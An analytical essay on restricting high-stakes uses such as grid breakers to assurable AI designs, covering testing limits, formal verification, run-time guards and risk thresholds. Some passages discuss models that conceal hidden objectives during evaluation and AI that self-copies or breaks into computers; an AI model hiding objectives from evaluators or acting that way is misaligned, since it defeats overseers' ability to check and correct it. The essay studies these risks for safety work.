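# Reserving assurable AI designs for high-stakes uses while trained models serve elsewhere

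## What the proposal says and which objection it answers

Most AI systems now in wide use are trained models, which are programs, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from fitting data rather than from a written specification. Nobody can yet prove much about how the largest of them will behave. Some researchers who worry about catastrophe from AI therefore want people to build it from parts that engineers understand and can check, as they already do with aircraft and reactors. Critics usually answer that such AI would be too weak or too expensive to compete with deep learning, the method behind today's neural networks.

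Supporters of one proposal accept much of the critics' objection but still try to preserve safety. They would require assurable designs only where failure would be catastrophic or irreversible, and allow trained models everywhere else. Assurance here means justified confidence, backed by evidence others can check, that a system will behave acceptably in a stated setting. A design is assurable if that confidence can reach the level the stakes require, whether through proof, a sound bound on the chance of failure, or full analysis of its workings.

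### An electricity grid

One example is a company that runs a national electricity grid. Protective breakers at its substations cut off a line within a fraction of a second when a fault sends too much current through it. In the control room, staff and software match generation to demand minute by minute and decide which power stations run. A team of engineers writes and revises the code for the breakers and the control room. In the head office, people use a chatbot to draft letters and summarise reports. The chatbot is a general-purpose model, meaning a trained model that users can put to many tasks its makers did not pick in advance.

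A breaker that stays closed during a fault can wreck equipment, while one that opens for no reason shifts its load onto neighbouring lines, which may then trip too. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists grid control among safety-critical systems, those whose failure can harm people, property or the environment. In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, Dalrymple (2025) estimated that the April 2025 outage in Spain and Portugal caused at least eight deaths and billions of euros in damage.

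The company also has good reason to want trained models in the control room. Balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022/3, according to ARIA (2024), a British public funder of research. A method that cut that cost by one per cent would save £70 million a year.

### How a trained model differs from engineered software

Suppose the company asks a certifier to approve new software for its breakers. If engineers wrote that software in the traditional way, they first listed the hazards and estimated how bad and how frequent each might be. From these they derived requirements, and from the requirements a specification for every component, stating precisely what it must and must not do. One line might require a breaker to open if the current stays above a given value for a given number of milliseconds. The engineers then wrote the code, checked each component against its specification and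 the assembled system against the requirements, and gathered the results into a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is tolerable. A certifier who doubts a step can find the relevant line of the specification and the code that implements it.

Now suppose the engineers trained a model instead. They collected and labelled recordings of faults and normal operation, and set up a network with millions of adjustable numbers. An algorithm then changed those numbers a little at a time to reduce a "loss function", which measures the model's errors on the recordings. The model may well spot faults that the hand-written rule would miss, but the certifier has very little to check it against. As the National Academies point out, the nearest thing to a specification is the set of training examples, and those examples don't specify what the model should do in a case unlike any of them.

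Nobody can yet find the gaps in what a large network has learned by inspecting its parameters. The certifier also cannot mark off the conditions that the training data covered, because sensor recordings are so detailed that each one differs from every other in many ways, and the model is poor at detecting when an input is new. Statistical theory gives bounds on a model's error in new cases, but they rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice. An attacker can also cause large mistakes by making small changes to an input.

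That leaves testing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in. One may conclude that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles, but even this is generous. A system that fails with probability p on each trial gets through n independent trials without failing with probability (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np), so a car that failed exactly once per million miles on average would pass the test 37% of the time. Lowering that figure to 5% takes three million miles. The inference also holds only while conditions stay the same. If other drivers start to behave more aggressively around self-driving cars, a concern the paper raises, the miles already recorded become much weaker evidence.

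Testing breakers and flight controls to the required standard would take too many trials to be practical. The National Academies give one in a billion as a common ceiling on the error rate of a safety-critical system. By the formula above, showing that a system meets it would take about three billion trials typical of future service, without one failure. The National Academies compare this ceiling with the 97% accuracy of a leading image classifier on a standard benchmark. The gap is enormous, though the exact ratio means little because one rate counts mistakes per picture and the other counts failures of a whole system. Their committee wants engineers to design whole systems that reach the target even though the trained part cannot, and does not conclude that trained parts must be kept out. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concedes that present methods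 of proof and quantitative bounding cannot support strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced models.

Hand-written software is not necessarily safe either. Its programmers can forget a case, and it tends to fail in situations they did not foresee. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi 2026) describes the choice as a trade-off between reliability and flexibility, and cites an Arizona State University experiment that shows both. Researchers gave block-stacking puzzles to o1-preview, a language model that OpenAI released in September 2024, and to Fast Downward, an older kind of planning program coded by hand. The model solved 97.8% of the standard puzzles but only 23.63% of those that needed twenty steps or more. The planner solved them all. Models have improved a lot since then, and a current one might do the same. A certifier would still care that the planner's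 method guarantees its answers on untested puzzles, while even a perfect score covers only the puzzles in the test. But the planner can only plan, so it could not read an engineer's email describing the problem.

### The objection and the reply

If assurable designs give up that much flexibility, a company or country that insists on them will fall behind one that does not. *Desiderata for AI alignment*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, states this competitiveness objection most plainly. Christiano remarks that avoiding unsafe AI is easy, since one can always build a spreadsheet instead; the question is how much one has to sacrifice. People who want reliable control over their systems must give up some efficiency, and others will refuse to. So by default the most efficient systems go to whoever will accept the largest risk of catastrophe. Regulation might stop this within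 one country, though with difficulty, but a country that holds its own industry back risks being overtaken by a less prudent one.

If Christiano is right, the cautious party loses the race and someone else builds the dangerous system anyway, so the cautious party's sacrifice doesn't improve safety. This makes the objection stronger than a complaint about lost profits. The cautious party could lose on performance, cost or date, which *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) treats separately.

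Companies press a cruder version of this objection on governments. Russell (2024), in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, summarises it roughly as follows: if you demand a high-confidence statement that our systems are safe, we cannot supply one, and then the Chinese will take over the world. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replies that the companies caused this difficulty themselves by choosing a technology that nobody can make such statements about. That seems fair on who should carry the burden of proof. It is a weaker answer to Christiano, because a foreign rival that made the same choice would still be competing. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more boldly that AI with guarantees can plausibly stay competitive with AI without them. If they are right for every use, there is no need to divide the work between the two kinds of AI.

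The division is for people who doubt that. It starts from Christiano's concession that society will be able and willing to accept some loss of efficiency for safety, and that coordination gets harder as the loss grows. A smaller loss should then make agreement easier. If the restriction applies to breakers and reactor controls but not to drug discovery, translation or office work, a country that accepts it gives up little, and a rival that refuses it gains little. Christiano's own standard for success is much stricter, though, because he wants the share of resources spent on alignment to shrink towards zero as systems grow more powerful. A rule that bars the strongest technology from certain jobs could mean giving up more efficiency every year as that technology improves.

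### The argument

Set out in steps, the case for the division needs four premises.

P1. Regulators can identify the uses in which failure is catastrophic or irreversible.

P2. Assurable designs can do those jobs at a bearable loss.

P3. Regulators and operators can keep trained models out of those uses.

P4. They can keep what trained models do elsewhere from becoming catastrophic.

Conclusion: a society that adopts the division keeps most of the benefit of AI and removes the worst of the risk.

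The uses that P1 identifies are the restricted uses, where only assurable designs may serve. P1 seems the most modest of the four premises, since safety engineers already grade systems by what their failure would do. The National Academies suggest the lowest of four standard grades for traffic lights and the highest for an airliner's flight controls. But the first half of the conclusion follows only if restricted uses make up a small part of what people want AI for, and none of the premises guarantees that. A regulator who restricted every program connected to something important would satisfy P1 but leave hardly any uses for trained models.

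On P2, supporters can point to fields where simple methods perform about as well as complex ones. *Epistemic Compression* (2026), a paper in favour of inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, predicts that in clinical trials up to 2029, large black-box models will often show no clinically meaningful advantage over simple bedside scores in forecasting death, readmission or sepsis. This is a forecast, and it concerns only medicine. The paper also draws only on fields that have published comparisons under changed conditions, which may not be typical. Supporters can also cite Russell's "formal oracle", an AI that only chooses the next valid step in a proof or calculation. Such a system could not lie about what follows from its inputs, and Russell expects it to be worth a great deal of money. The grid company would want to know how much of its £70 million it could get that way.

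P3 is a claim about enforcement. It fails wherever there is leakage, meaning that a trained model influences a restricted use, by any route, without the required assurance, even if the model doesn't run there.

P4 is easy to overlook, but it may well be the most important premise for anyone whose main fear is loss of control. Russell would forbid any AI to copy itself without permission, break into other computers or advise terrorists on biological weapons, among other things. A model could do all three from an ordinary office account, with no connection to a breaker or reactor. Without P4, the argument can show at most that certain dangerous machines will have sound controls, which would be worth having but is much less than removing the worst of the risk.

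### Three versions of the line

People who favour some such division do not all put the line in the same place, and the premises change their meaning with it.

One version of the proposal sets requirements by use, so a high-stakes job needs an assurable design whatever system is being considered for it. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine government agencies, advises against letting large language models make safety decisions for industrial machinery, which is a mild form of this approach. At the grid company, the breakers and the safety functions of the control room would need assurable designs, and the office could keep its chatbot. This is the version that the four premises fit without changes.

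A second version sets requirements by capability. *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) proposes tiers in which only systems strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence all at once would need formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets its specification under stated assumptions. P1 then becomes a claim about measuring systems, and P4 becomes the assumption that systems below the top tier, under their lighter rules, cannot do catastrophic harm. For the grid company, the result would be nearly the reverse of the first. A small trained model that forecasts demand could work in the control room without this proof, while a powerful autonomous agent would need it even to answer office mail.

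The third version draws the line within a single system. A trained model proposes actions, and a run-time guard, a simple verified component, checks each proposal during operation and overrides the unsafe ones. The British programme Safeguarded AI began in 2024 to build consensus that powerful AI should interact with the world only through verifiable "gatekeepers" of this kind. Its director now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely (Ammann 2026, *Safeguarded AI*). This version makes P3 weaker and perhaps easier to satisfy, because it allows a trained model in the restricted use as long as the guard can override it. In the control room, the model could suggest which power stations to run, and the guard would reject any schedule that overloaded a line. Much of the £70 million might remain under this arrangement, provided that somebody can specify everything the guard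 has to check.

The company's engineers don't fit neatly into any of the three, because they work at desks with ordinary office software, but what they write ends up in the breakers.

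## What makes a design assurable

Wherever a regulator puts the line, a certifier will have to decide whether a particular design is good enough for a restricted use. The National Research Council pointed out in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so the certifier needs a precise claim to assess. For the grid company, the claim might be that a breaker opens within a tenth of a second of a fault in all but one case in ten million. The company could support it with test results, a certificate that its engineers followed a recognised standard, a design simple enough for the certifier to read, a formal proof, or a sound bound on the probability of failure. These kinds of evidence justify quite different conclusions.

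### What testing can show

The calculation for the self-driving car works for hours as well as miles. If a system fails at random at a constant rate and runs for T hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its hourly failure rate is (ln 20)/T, or about 3/T. Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours therefore takes about three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years. If the engineers changed the software in that time, they would have to start again, because the change could introduce a new fault.

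Two papers from 1993 made this problem well known among safety engineers. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and ten thousand copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

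Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. In the first, engineers repair each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extend the curve. Using data from six programs, they calculated that finding the last bug that needed fixing would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. In the second, three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several AI models in a similar way to detect malicious inputs, and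 note that the calculation requires independent failures. Models trained on much the same data probably don't fail independently.

The other paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by Littlewood and Strigini (1993), examines what an observer should believe after a test with no failures. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without failure should give a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to another t hours without failure. So if a system has run for a year without failure, this observer should give it an even chance of running for another. Someone with a strong prior belief in the system can be more confident, but mostly because of that belief. In one of the paper's examples, to expect a million hours without failure after a thousand-hour test, an observer must have more or less expected them beforehand.

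Equipment that rarely has to act is easier to test. A breaker's reliability is best stated as a probability of failure per fault, and the same rule applies with faults in place of hours. If one failure in ten thousand faults were acceptable, 30,000 realistic test faults would be enough, and a computer could simulate them. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor had to meet a limit of one failure in ten million, which would take 30 million tests. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accept that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then about the accuracy of the simulator and of whatever checks each response.

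These results, like the car's, hold only while conditions stay the same, and an opponent can change the conditions. Russell (2023) reports in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* that an average player used an unusual but legal style of play to beat some Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. Ordinary games against strong players had not exposed the weakness.

General-purpose models raise a further difficulty because they may behave differently when their inputs look like a test. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability, or bound its bias, but deny that they can show the absence of a hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective throughout an evaluation leaves the same record as a model that has none, so the record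 should not change anyone's opinion about which kind of model was tested.

That is correct if the concealment is perfect. A model that conceals its objective only most of the time would eventually produce a revealing answer, so a long clean record is some evidence that it has no hidden objective. But nobody can say how strong that evidence is without knowing how good the concealment is. Seth and Sankarapu would add evidence from inside the model. They cite experiments in which simple classifiers, reading a model's internal activity, caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. This is impressive but far from one in a billion, and outside inspectors rarely get the necessary access. Seth and Sankarapu think the study of models' internals is too immature to close the gap alone.

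According to the National Academies report, which describes knowledge at the end of 2024, trained components fall short of safety-critical standards for a more basic reason. The statistical assumptions behind them discount rare events, which are most of what a safety engineer worries about. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Durrett and colleagues, 2025) likewise found no safety guarantees for today's complex models, and the Singapore Consensus acknowledges much the same about the most advanced ones.

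### Standards and readable designs

Ordinary flight software can't pass a billion-hour test either. Littlewood and Strigini once paraphrased the aviation software standard of the day roughly like this: the rules require a very low probability of failure, nobody can prove that a system achieves it, so certifiers will use some other, insufficient method. Yet airliners are extremely safe. According to a figure quoted by the National Academies, someone who flew every day at the 2022 accident rate would expect to wait about 25,000 years for a fatal accident.

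The other method is conformity with a standard. IEC 61508, for example, covers electronic safety systems in many industries and prescribes stricter working practices as the stakes rise. A certificate of conformity is evidence that the engineers followed those practices, but it does not establish how reliable the product is. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that users of the standard still had no agreed answer to that question. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its top level, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

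A good track record gives only limited assurance. If a method has produced n systems, all successful, and we began with no opinion about the method, the probability that the next system succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next system still has a one-in-twelve chance of failing. Even this estimate assumes that the next system is similar to the earlier ones, and software engineers have no agreed measure of similarity.

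A regulator who required a demonstrated rate of one failure in a billion hours would therefore exclude conventional software along with neural networks. The advantage of conventional software is that engineers can offer other evidence for it. They can keep the design simple, change little from one trusted version to the next, and trace each line of code to a requirement.

Readability is part of that advantage, and some models fitted to data are readable too. A doctor can read every rule in a bedside score that adds up points for age, pulse and blood pressure, work out its result for any patient, and notice if a rule is absurd. But a readable score can still be consistently wrong, and the doctor can't learn how often it will be wrong from the rules alone, because that depends on the patients.

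### Guaranteed safe AI

A formal proof covers cases that nobody tested. Suppose a proof shows that the breaker's code always sends the command to open within ten milliseconds of a reading above the limit. Then no sequence of readings, however strange, will make the code miss that deadline. But the proof covers only readings and commands. Whether the current stops also depends on the sensor, the metal contacts and the line.

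In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues describe how to extend such proofs from a program's outputs to the effects of those outputs. Their approach requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

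In this notation, a policy π gives the probability of each action after any history of observations and earlier actions. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, which allows for cases where the odds are unknown. A specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a number from 0 to 1, ψ(π, m), which the verifier calculates or estimates. For the breaker, π is the control software, and m describes the possible faults, the sensor's errors and the time the contacts take to part. ψ(π, m) could be the highest probability, over everything m allows, that a fault lasts longer than a tenth of a second. The breaker passes if the verifier shows that this probability is below one in ten million.

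Dalrymple and colleagues grade the world model, the specification and the verifier by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The lowest grade has no world model, which leaves assumptions about the world implicit in the training data. Higher grades run from black-box simulators to causal models that human experts have fully audited, and then to models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. At the top, no world model is needed because the specification must hold in every possible world. Specifications range from none, through rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets, to formal rules written by hand, and finally to a complete account of everything people want, which nobody knows how to write. The verifier has eleven levels.

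| Level | What the verifier does | What one may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee | Nothing about the risk |
| 1–3 | Runs tests, at first improvised, then standardised, then partly randomised | These tests found no failure |
| 4–5 | Searches automatically for inputs that cause failure, at level 5 with a view of the system's internal states | A determined search found no failure |
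| 6–7 | Runs a search that would cover every input if it continued for ever | Confidence should grow with time, but nobody knows how fast |
| 8 | Runs such a search with a formula for how much it has covered | A known share of the possibilities remains unchecked |
| 9 | Proves a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero | The true probability is no higher, if the world model is right |
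| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to follow | As at level 9, and people can check the reasoning themselves |

Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees. A sound bound is deduced from the world model rather than inferred from a sample of past runs, as the 3/T bound is, so it covers every situation the model describes, including those that have never happened. Such bounds are hard to obtain. Even simple properties of ordinary programs take scarce specialists a great deal of work to prove, although Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to take over much of it.

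The framework sets no condition on how the AI was made. If the verifier can show that a neural network's outputs meet the specification, the whole system has its guarantee even if nobody understands the network. A trained system can therefore be assurable, and a regulator who banned neural networks from restricted uses would exclude some designs that meet this definition.

### Russell's well-founded AI

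Russell, a co-author of that paper, also promotes an approach based on examining the system's inner workings. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Russell calls AI "well-founded" if people can understand rigorously how it works, what it knows and wants, and what it will do. Engineers would build it from elements they understand, combined in ways they understand, so that they could analyse the whole as they would a nuclear power plant. Russell told the US Senate that AI research worked this way for most of its history.

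Well-founded AI can still learn. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, compares its representations to science, which is modular and has well-defined meanings, yet was all learned from data. The main tool is probabilistic programming, in which a programmer writes a model of how some part of the world produces observations, and a general algorithm infers the likely causes of those observations. The monitoring system for the nuclear test ban treaty began as such a model, written in a few minutes. In operation, it may handle hundreds of thousands of uncertain quantities at once. Russell thought it likely in 2022 that AI would return to such systems within a decade, with deep learning connecting them to raw images and sound, but so far the field has mostly moved away from them.

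The treaty monitor shows that the approach can handle a hard, important but narrow job. It is less clear whether it would work for broader jobs, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a reason for doubt. Writing an understandable model of the world may be far easier than building an understandable system that acts skilfully in it, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than any method of playing it well. If so, engineers would do better to verify what a system does than to insist on understanding how it decides.

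People can find out only by observation whether the sensors, the wiring and the outside world match the designers' description. Russell has also said that AI will be safe by construction and need no testing if researchers do their job right, but that goes too far, because someone would still have to make those observations.

### When the world model or the specification is wrong

The main objection to the whole idea also starts from the fact that a proof holds relative to a world model and a specification, either of which may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini made the point about world models in 1993, writing that proofs apply to a formal description of a product and not to the product in the real world. Bridge builders face the same gap and allow for it by making the bridge stronger than their calculations require. Programmers usually can't do this, because most software has no single quantity,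 like the weight on a bridge, that brings it steadily closer to failure as it increases.

The gap has caused real failures. Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the hardware, whose correct operation was an assumption of the proofs. They also acknowledge that perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic to humans, since that depends on facts about human cells.

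A wrong specification may be worse, because a capable system will exploit it. Nobody has a formal definition of harm that fits every case, so engineers specify something easier to measure that normally accompanies harm. A system that searches hard for the best plan the specification allows tends to find plans that satisfy the measure but still cause harm. For example, a grid controller whose only rule was to keep every line below its limit could comply by cutting power to a town.

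Dalrymple and colleagues make three replies about the world model. The first is that the model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens when knowledge is poor. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

A flight controller that acts ten times a second takes 360,000 steps in a ten-hour flight. Under this formula, ε must be less than about three in a million billion to keep the risk for the whole flight below one in a billion. Butler and Finelli derived the same figure for the errors that flight software may make per input, and showed that no feasible amount of testing could confirm it. So the proof moves the problem of very rare events from the program to the world model, where testing cannot settle it either.

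The move still helps because many systems can share one world model, and generations of engineers have checked the laws of electric circuits far more thoroughly than any company will check its breakers. The formula also describes the worst case, since a small error in the model need not cause an accident. Bridges are an encouraging precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade, even though it never described bridges perfectly.

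The second reply is that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must be able to predict the world well. This seems right, but such a model might exist only as billions of numbers inside the AI, where no auditor could check it. The guarantee also has to cover every way the system could do harm, whereas a plan can succeed with good predictions about a few people and machines.

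Their last reply is that the objection applies to every approach to safety. Anyone who calls a system safe relies on beliefs about the world, and a written model at least exposes those beliefs to criticism. This is a strong answer to someone who prefers testing. It is weaker as a defence of the division, which requires as much assurance as the stakes demand. If no approach provides that much for some job, the job has no assurable design, even if a written model is better than the alternatives.

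This is most likely to happen with human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a model of people that is both readable and highly accurate. They propose instead to list a range of things people might do and require the system to be safe whichever they choose. This requirement makes the system more cautious. If the model allows a pedestrian to step off the kerb at any moment, a car may have no provably safe way to drive down a busy street except very slowly.

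### Which jobs can be specified

P2, the claim that assurable designs can do the restricted jobs at a bearable loss, requires that an assurable design be possible for each of those jobs. One is most likely to be possible where people can state an acceptable outcome in physical or digital terms and understand the surroundings well. Engineers already write formal specifications for keeping a drone inside a safe region or a robot clear of obstacles, and Russell describes proofs of correctness for chip designs and security protocols as routine. The grid company's breakers clearly meet both conditions. Much of its control room probably does too, because lines and generators have known numerical limits.

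A small change in what a design is required to do can make the requirement infeasible to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues list a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easy targets. A synthesiser that rejects every sequence anyone could use to cause harm is much harder, because its designers would need a model of how molecular structure leads to disease. Russell considers "safe" too general to define and would have developers prove that their systems never cross particular red lines. Engineers could plausibly formalise a rule against unauthorised self-copying, because it concerns events inside computers. A rule against helping terrorists build biological weapons is harder to formalise, because it depends on what a text means and what a reader could do with it.

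Driving is an intermediate case. Nobody can define exactly what makes an image a picture of a pedestrian, but engineers can specify how far the car must stay from anything in its path. If they can bound the vision system's mistakes, they can then try to prove that the car keeps that distance despite them.

Medical diagnosis, advice to a government in a crisis and the care of a frail person at home can all go badly and irreversibly wrong, and nobody has formally specified what doing them well means. P2 therefore fails at the first step for such jobs, and a rule that allowed only assurable designs would in practice leave the work to people. That is not always safer. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of surgery, where human error is common enough that a robot of only moderate dependability could often reduce the risk to the patient.

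## Which failures count as catastrophic or irreversible

P2 has to hold only for the uses on the restricted list. According to P1, regulators can draw up that list by identifying uses where failure is catastrophic or irreversible. Being catastrophic and being irreversible are different properties, and a regulator who relied on only one of them would produce an odd list.

### Severity, probability and permanence

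Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, describes risk as a combination of what can go wrong, how likely it is and how severe the outcome would be. P1 concerns only severity, which seems right because the likelihood of failure depends on the design, and nobody has chosen a design yet.

A catastrophe is a failure above some threshold of severity, but people set that threshold very differently. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, sets it at two deaths in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is about existential catastrophe, which means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A rule based on the FAA's threshold would cover school buses, but a rule limited to existential catastrophes might not cover even airliners.

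A harm is irreversible if nobody can restore what it destroyed. *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) explains that safety standards for machinery already use this idea. IEC 62061 has four grades of injury: those that need first aid; those that need a doctor; broken limbs and lost fingers; and death or the loss of an eye or arm. Although most broken legs heal, the standard counts the top two grades as irreversible.

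Losing a finger is irreversible but not catastrophic. If a payroll system fails to pay a million people for a week, the harm is large, but the employer can repair most of it by paying them. The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal caused both reversible and irreversible harm, because it cut off power temporarily and also led to deaths.

Taken literally, "catastrophic or irreversible" would restrict every bread slicer, because a bread slicer can do irreversible harm. Changing "or" to "and" would exclude a disaster that cost billions but could be repaired. A better measure is the loss that remains after all possible repairs, plus the cost of those repairs. Regulators could set a single threshold for that total, but they would still have to decide how high.

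### How engineers tie rigour to severity

Safety engineers have set such thresholds for decades. The FAA sorts failures into five classes and sets a maximum acceptable probability for each. SAE's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) describes how DO-178C, the guidance for certifying airborne software, matches each class to a design assurance level from A to E. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet and how many of those an independent reviewer must check. The objective counts in the table come from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*.

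| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Checked independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | 5 |
| Major | Possible injuries, much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 8 |
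| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 21 |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 | 33 |

The limit of one in a billion comes from rough estimates. According to the FAA, British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s started from about one severe accident per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems. That gave one in ten million for all such causes together. They later assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and divided the total equally among them. A regulator who used the same figure for AI would also be assuming at most a hundred such failures. If a general-purpose model had a million distinct ways to cause a catastrophe, nobody could list them all, and the same reasoning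 would allow each a probability of only one in ten trillion.

The FAA also requires, with narrow exceptions, that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. It classifies each failure by its effect on the whole aircraft, taking into account what the crew could reasonably do about it. At the grid company, the severity of a bad demand forecast would depend on whether the control-room staff could notice and correct it in time. An in-flight entertainment system needs almost no assurance of its own, but its manufacturer must still show that it won't harm other systems, for instance by starting a fire. By that standard, someone would have to show that the office chatbot's failures won't affect anything outside the office.

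Outside aviation, IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with ranges listed in Lundteigen's teaching slides. A SIL 1 function may fail one to ten out of every hundred times it has to act. The range falls tenfold with each level, so a SIL 4 function may fail one to ten times out of every 100,000. For functions that work continuously, the range falls from one to ten dangerous failures per million hours at SIL 1 to one to ten per billion hours at SIL 4. According to Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements*, critical functions in railway signalling often have to meet SIL 4.

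Engineers choose the level by comparing the danger with the risk people will accept. Guidance from IGEM, a British professional body for gas engineers, sets the highest tolerable frequency of an accident with N deaths at 0.01/N per year, or once in 5,000 years for fifty deaths. Suppose excess pressure would cause a fifty-death accident once a year if nothing stopped it. The shut-off system may then fail in at most one of every 5,000 cases, which is a SIL 3 requirement. IGEM says its chart has no specific provenance, although the chart agrees with a figure for fifty deaths from Britain's safety regulator.

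The grid company's target is one breaker failure in ten million faults, a hundred times stricter than the strict end of SIL 4. Adding a backup breaker would meet this target only if the two very rarely failed together.

IGEM's chart stops at 1,000 deaths. If we extended its formula to eight billion, an accident that killed everyone would be tolerable at most once in 800 billion years, nearly sixty times the age of the universe. No test or track record could confirm a rate that low, and the calculation still leaves out everyone who would have lived later. Regulators therefore can't use tolerable frequencies as a target for existential catastrophe and would have to argue directly about which systems could cause one.

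The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for a new edition of IEC 61508. The draft clarifies that AI is a class of software technology, but it adds few requirements and refers readers to outside guidance. A separate ISO/IEC scheme grades AI by how closely its use relates to a safety function.

### The value of waiting

Two economics papers from 1974 gave regulators a reason to treat a permanent loss differently from a repairable one, even when the two look equally large today. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of wilderness, and Henry, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that a planner who replaces uncertain future benefits with their averages will make irreversible decisions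 too often, even if indifferent to risk. The averages don't account for the fact that the planner can still build the road next year, after learning more, but cannot put back the forest.

Suppose the grid company is considering a new control system. With probability 0.9 the system is sound and gains the company £10 million. With probability 0.1 it has a flaw and causes a permanent loss of £80 million. The expected value of deploying it now is 0.9 × £10m − 0.1 × £80m = £1m. If the company can first spend £2 million on a delay that reveals which kind of system it has, it will deploy only a sound one, and the expected value of waiting is 0.9 × £10m − £2m = £7m.

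If engineers could withdraw a flawed system after a loss of only 5, deploying at once would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, which beats waiting. In general, waiting is better whenever pL > c, where p is the probability of a flaw, L is the lasting loss it causes, and c is the cost of waiting. The gain from a sound system doesn't affect the choice because the company gets it either way. In this example, the company should wait if the lasting loss is above 20.

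The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. In the example it is 8, because the information raises the expected result from 1 to 9 before the cost of the delay. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes this from the net value of keeping the option open, which is 8 − 2 = 6 after subtracting that cost.

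The argument works only if the company learns something by waiting. If its tests catch a flawed system with probability q, waiting is worth 7 − 8(1 − q), which beats deploying at once only when q is above a quarter. If the flaw were perfectly hidden from the tests, q would be zero, and waiting would leave the company 2 worse off than deploying at once. The worry about hidden objectives that Seth and Sankarapu raise therefore weakens the case for delaying and testing, and strengthens the case for designs that people can check in some other way.

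Waiting can also cause permanent losses. The OECD makes this point about policy costs, citing money invested in fishing fleets that have no other use. A graver example is a patient who dies while a hospital waits for a better system. The irreversibility effect also has technical exceptions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

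### Low-stakes settings

Deploying immediately was worth 8.5 only because somebody would notice the flaw and withdraw the system in time. Christiano uses a similar condition to define low-stakes settings in *Low stakes alignment* (2021). In these settings, people care very little about any small number of an AI's decisions, and care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. When conditions change, the AI may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before anything irreversible happens.

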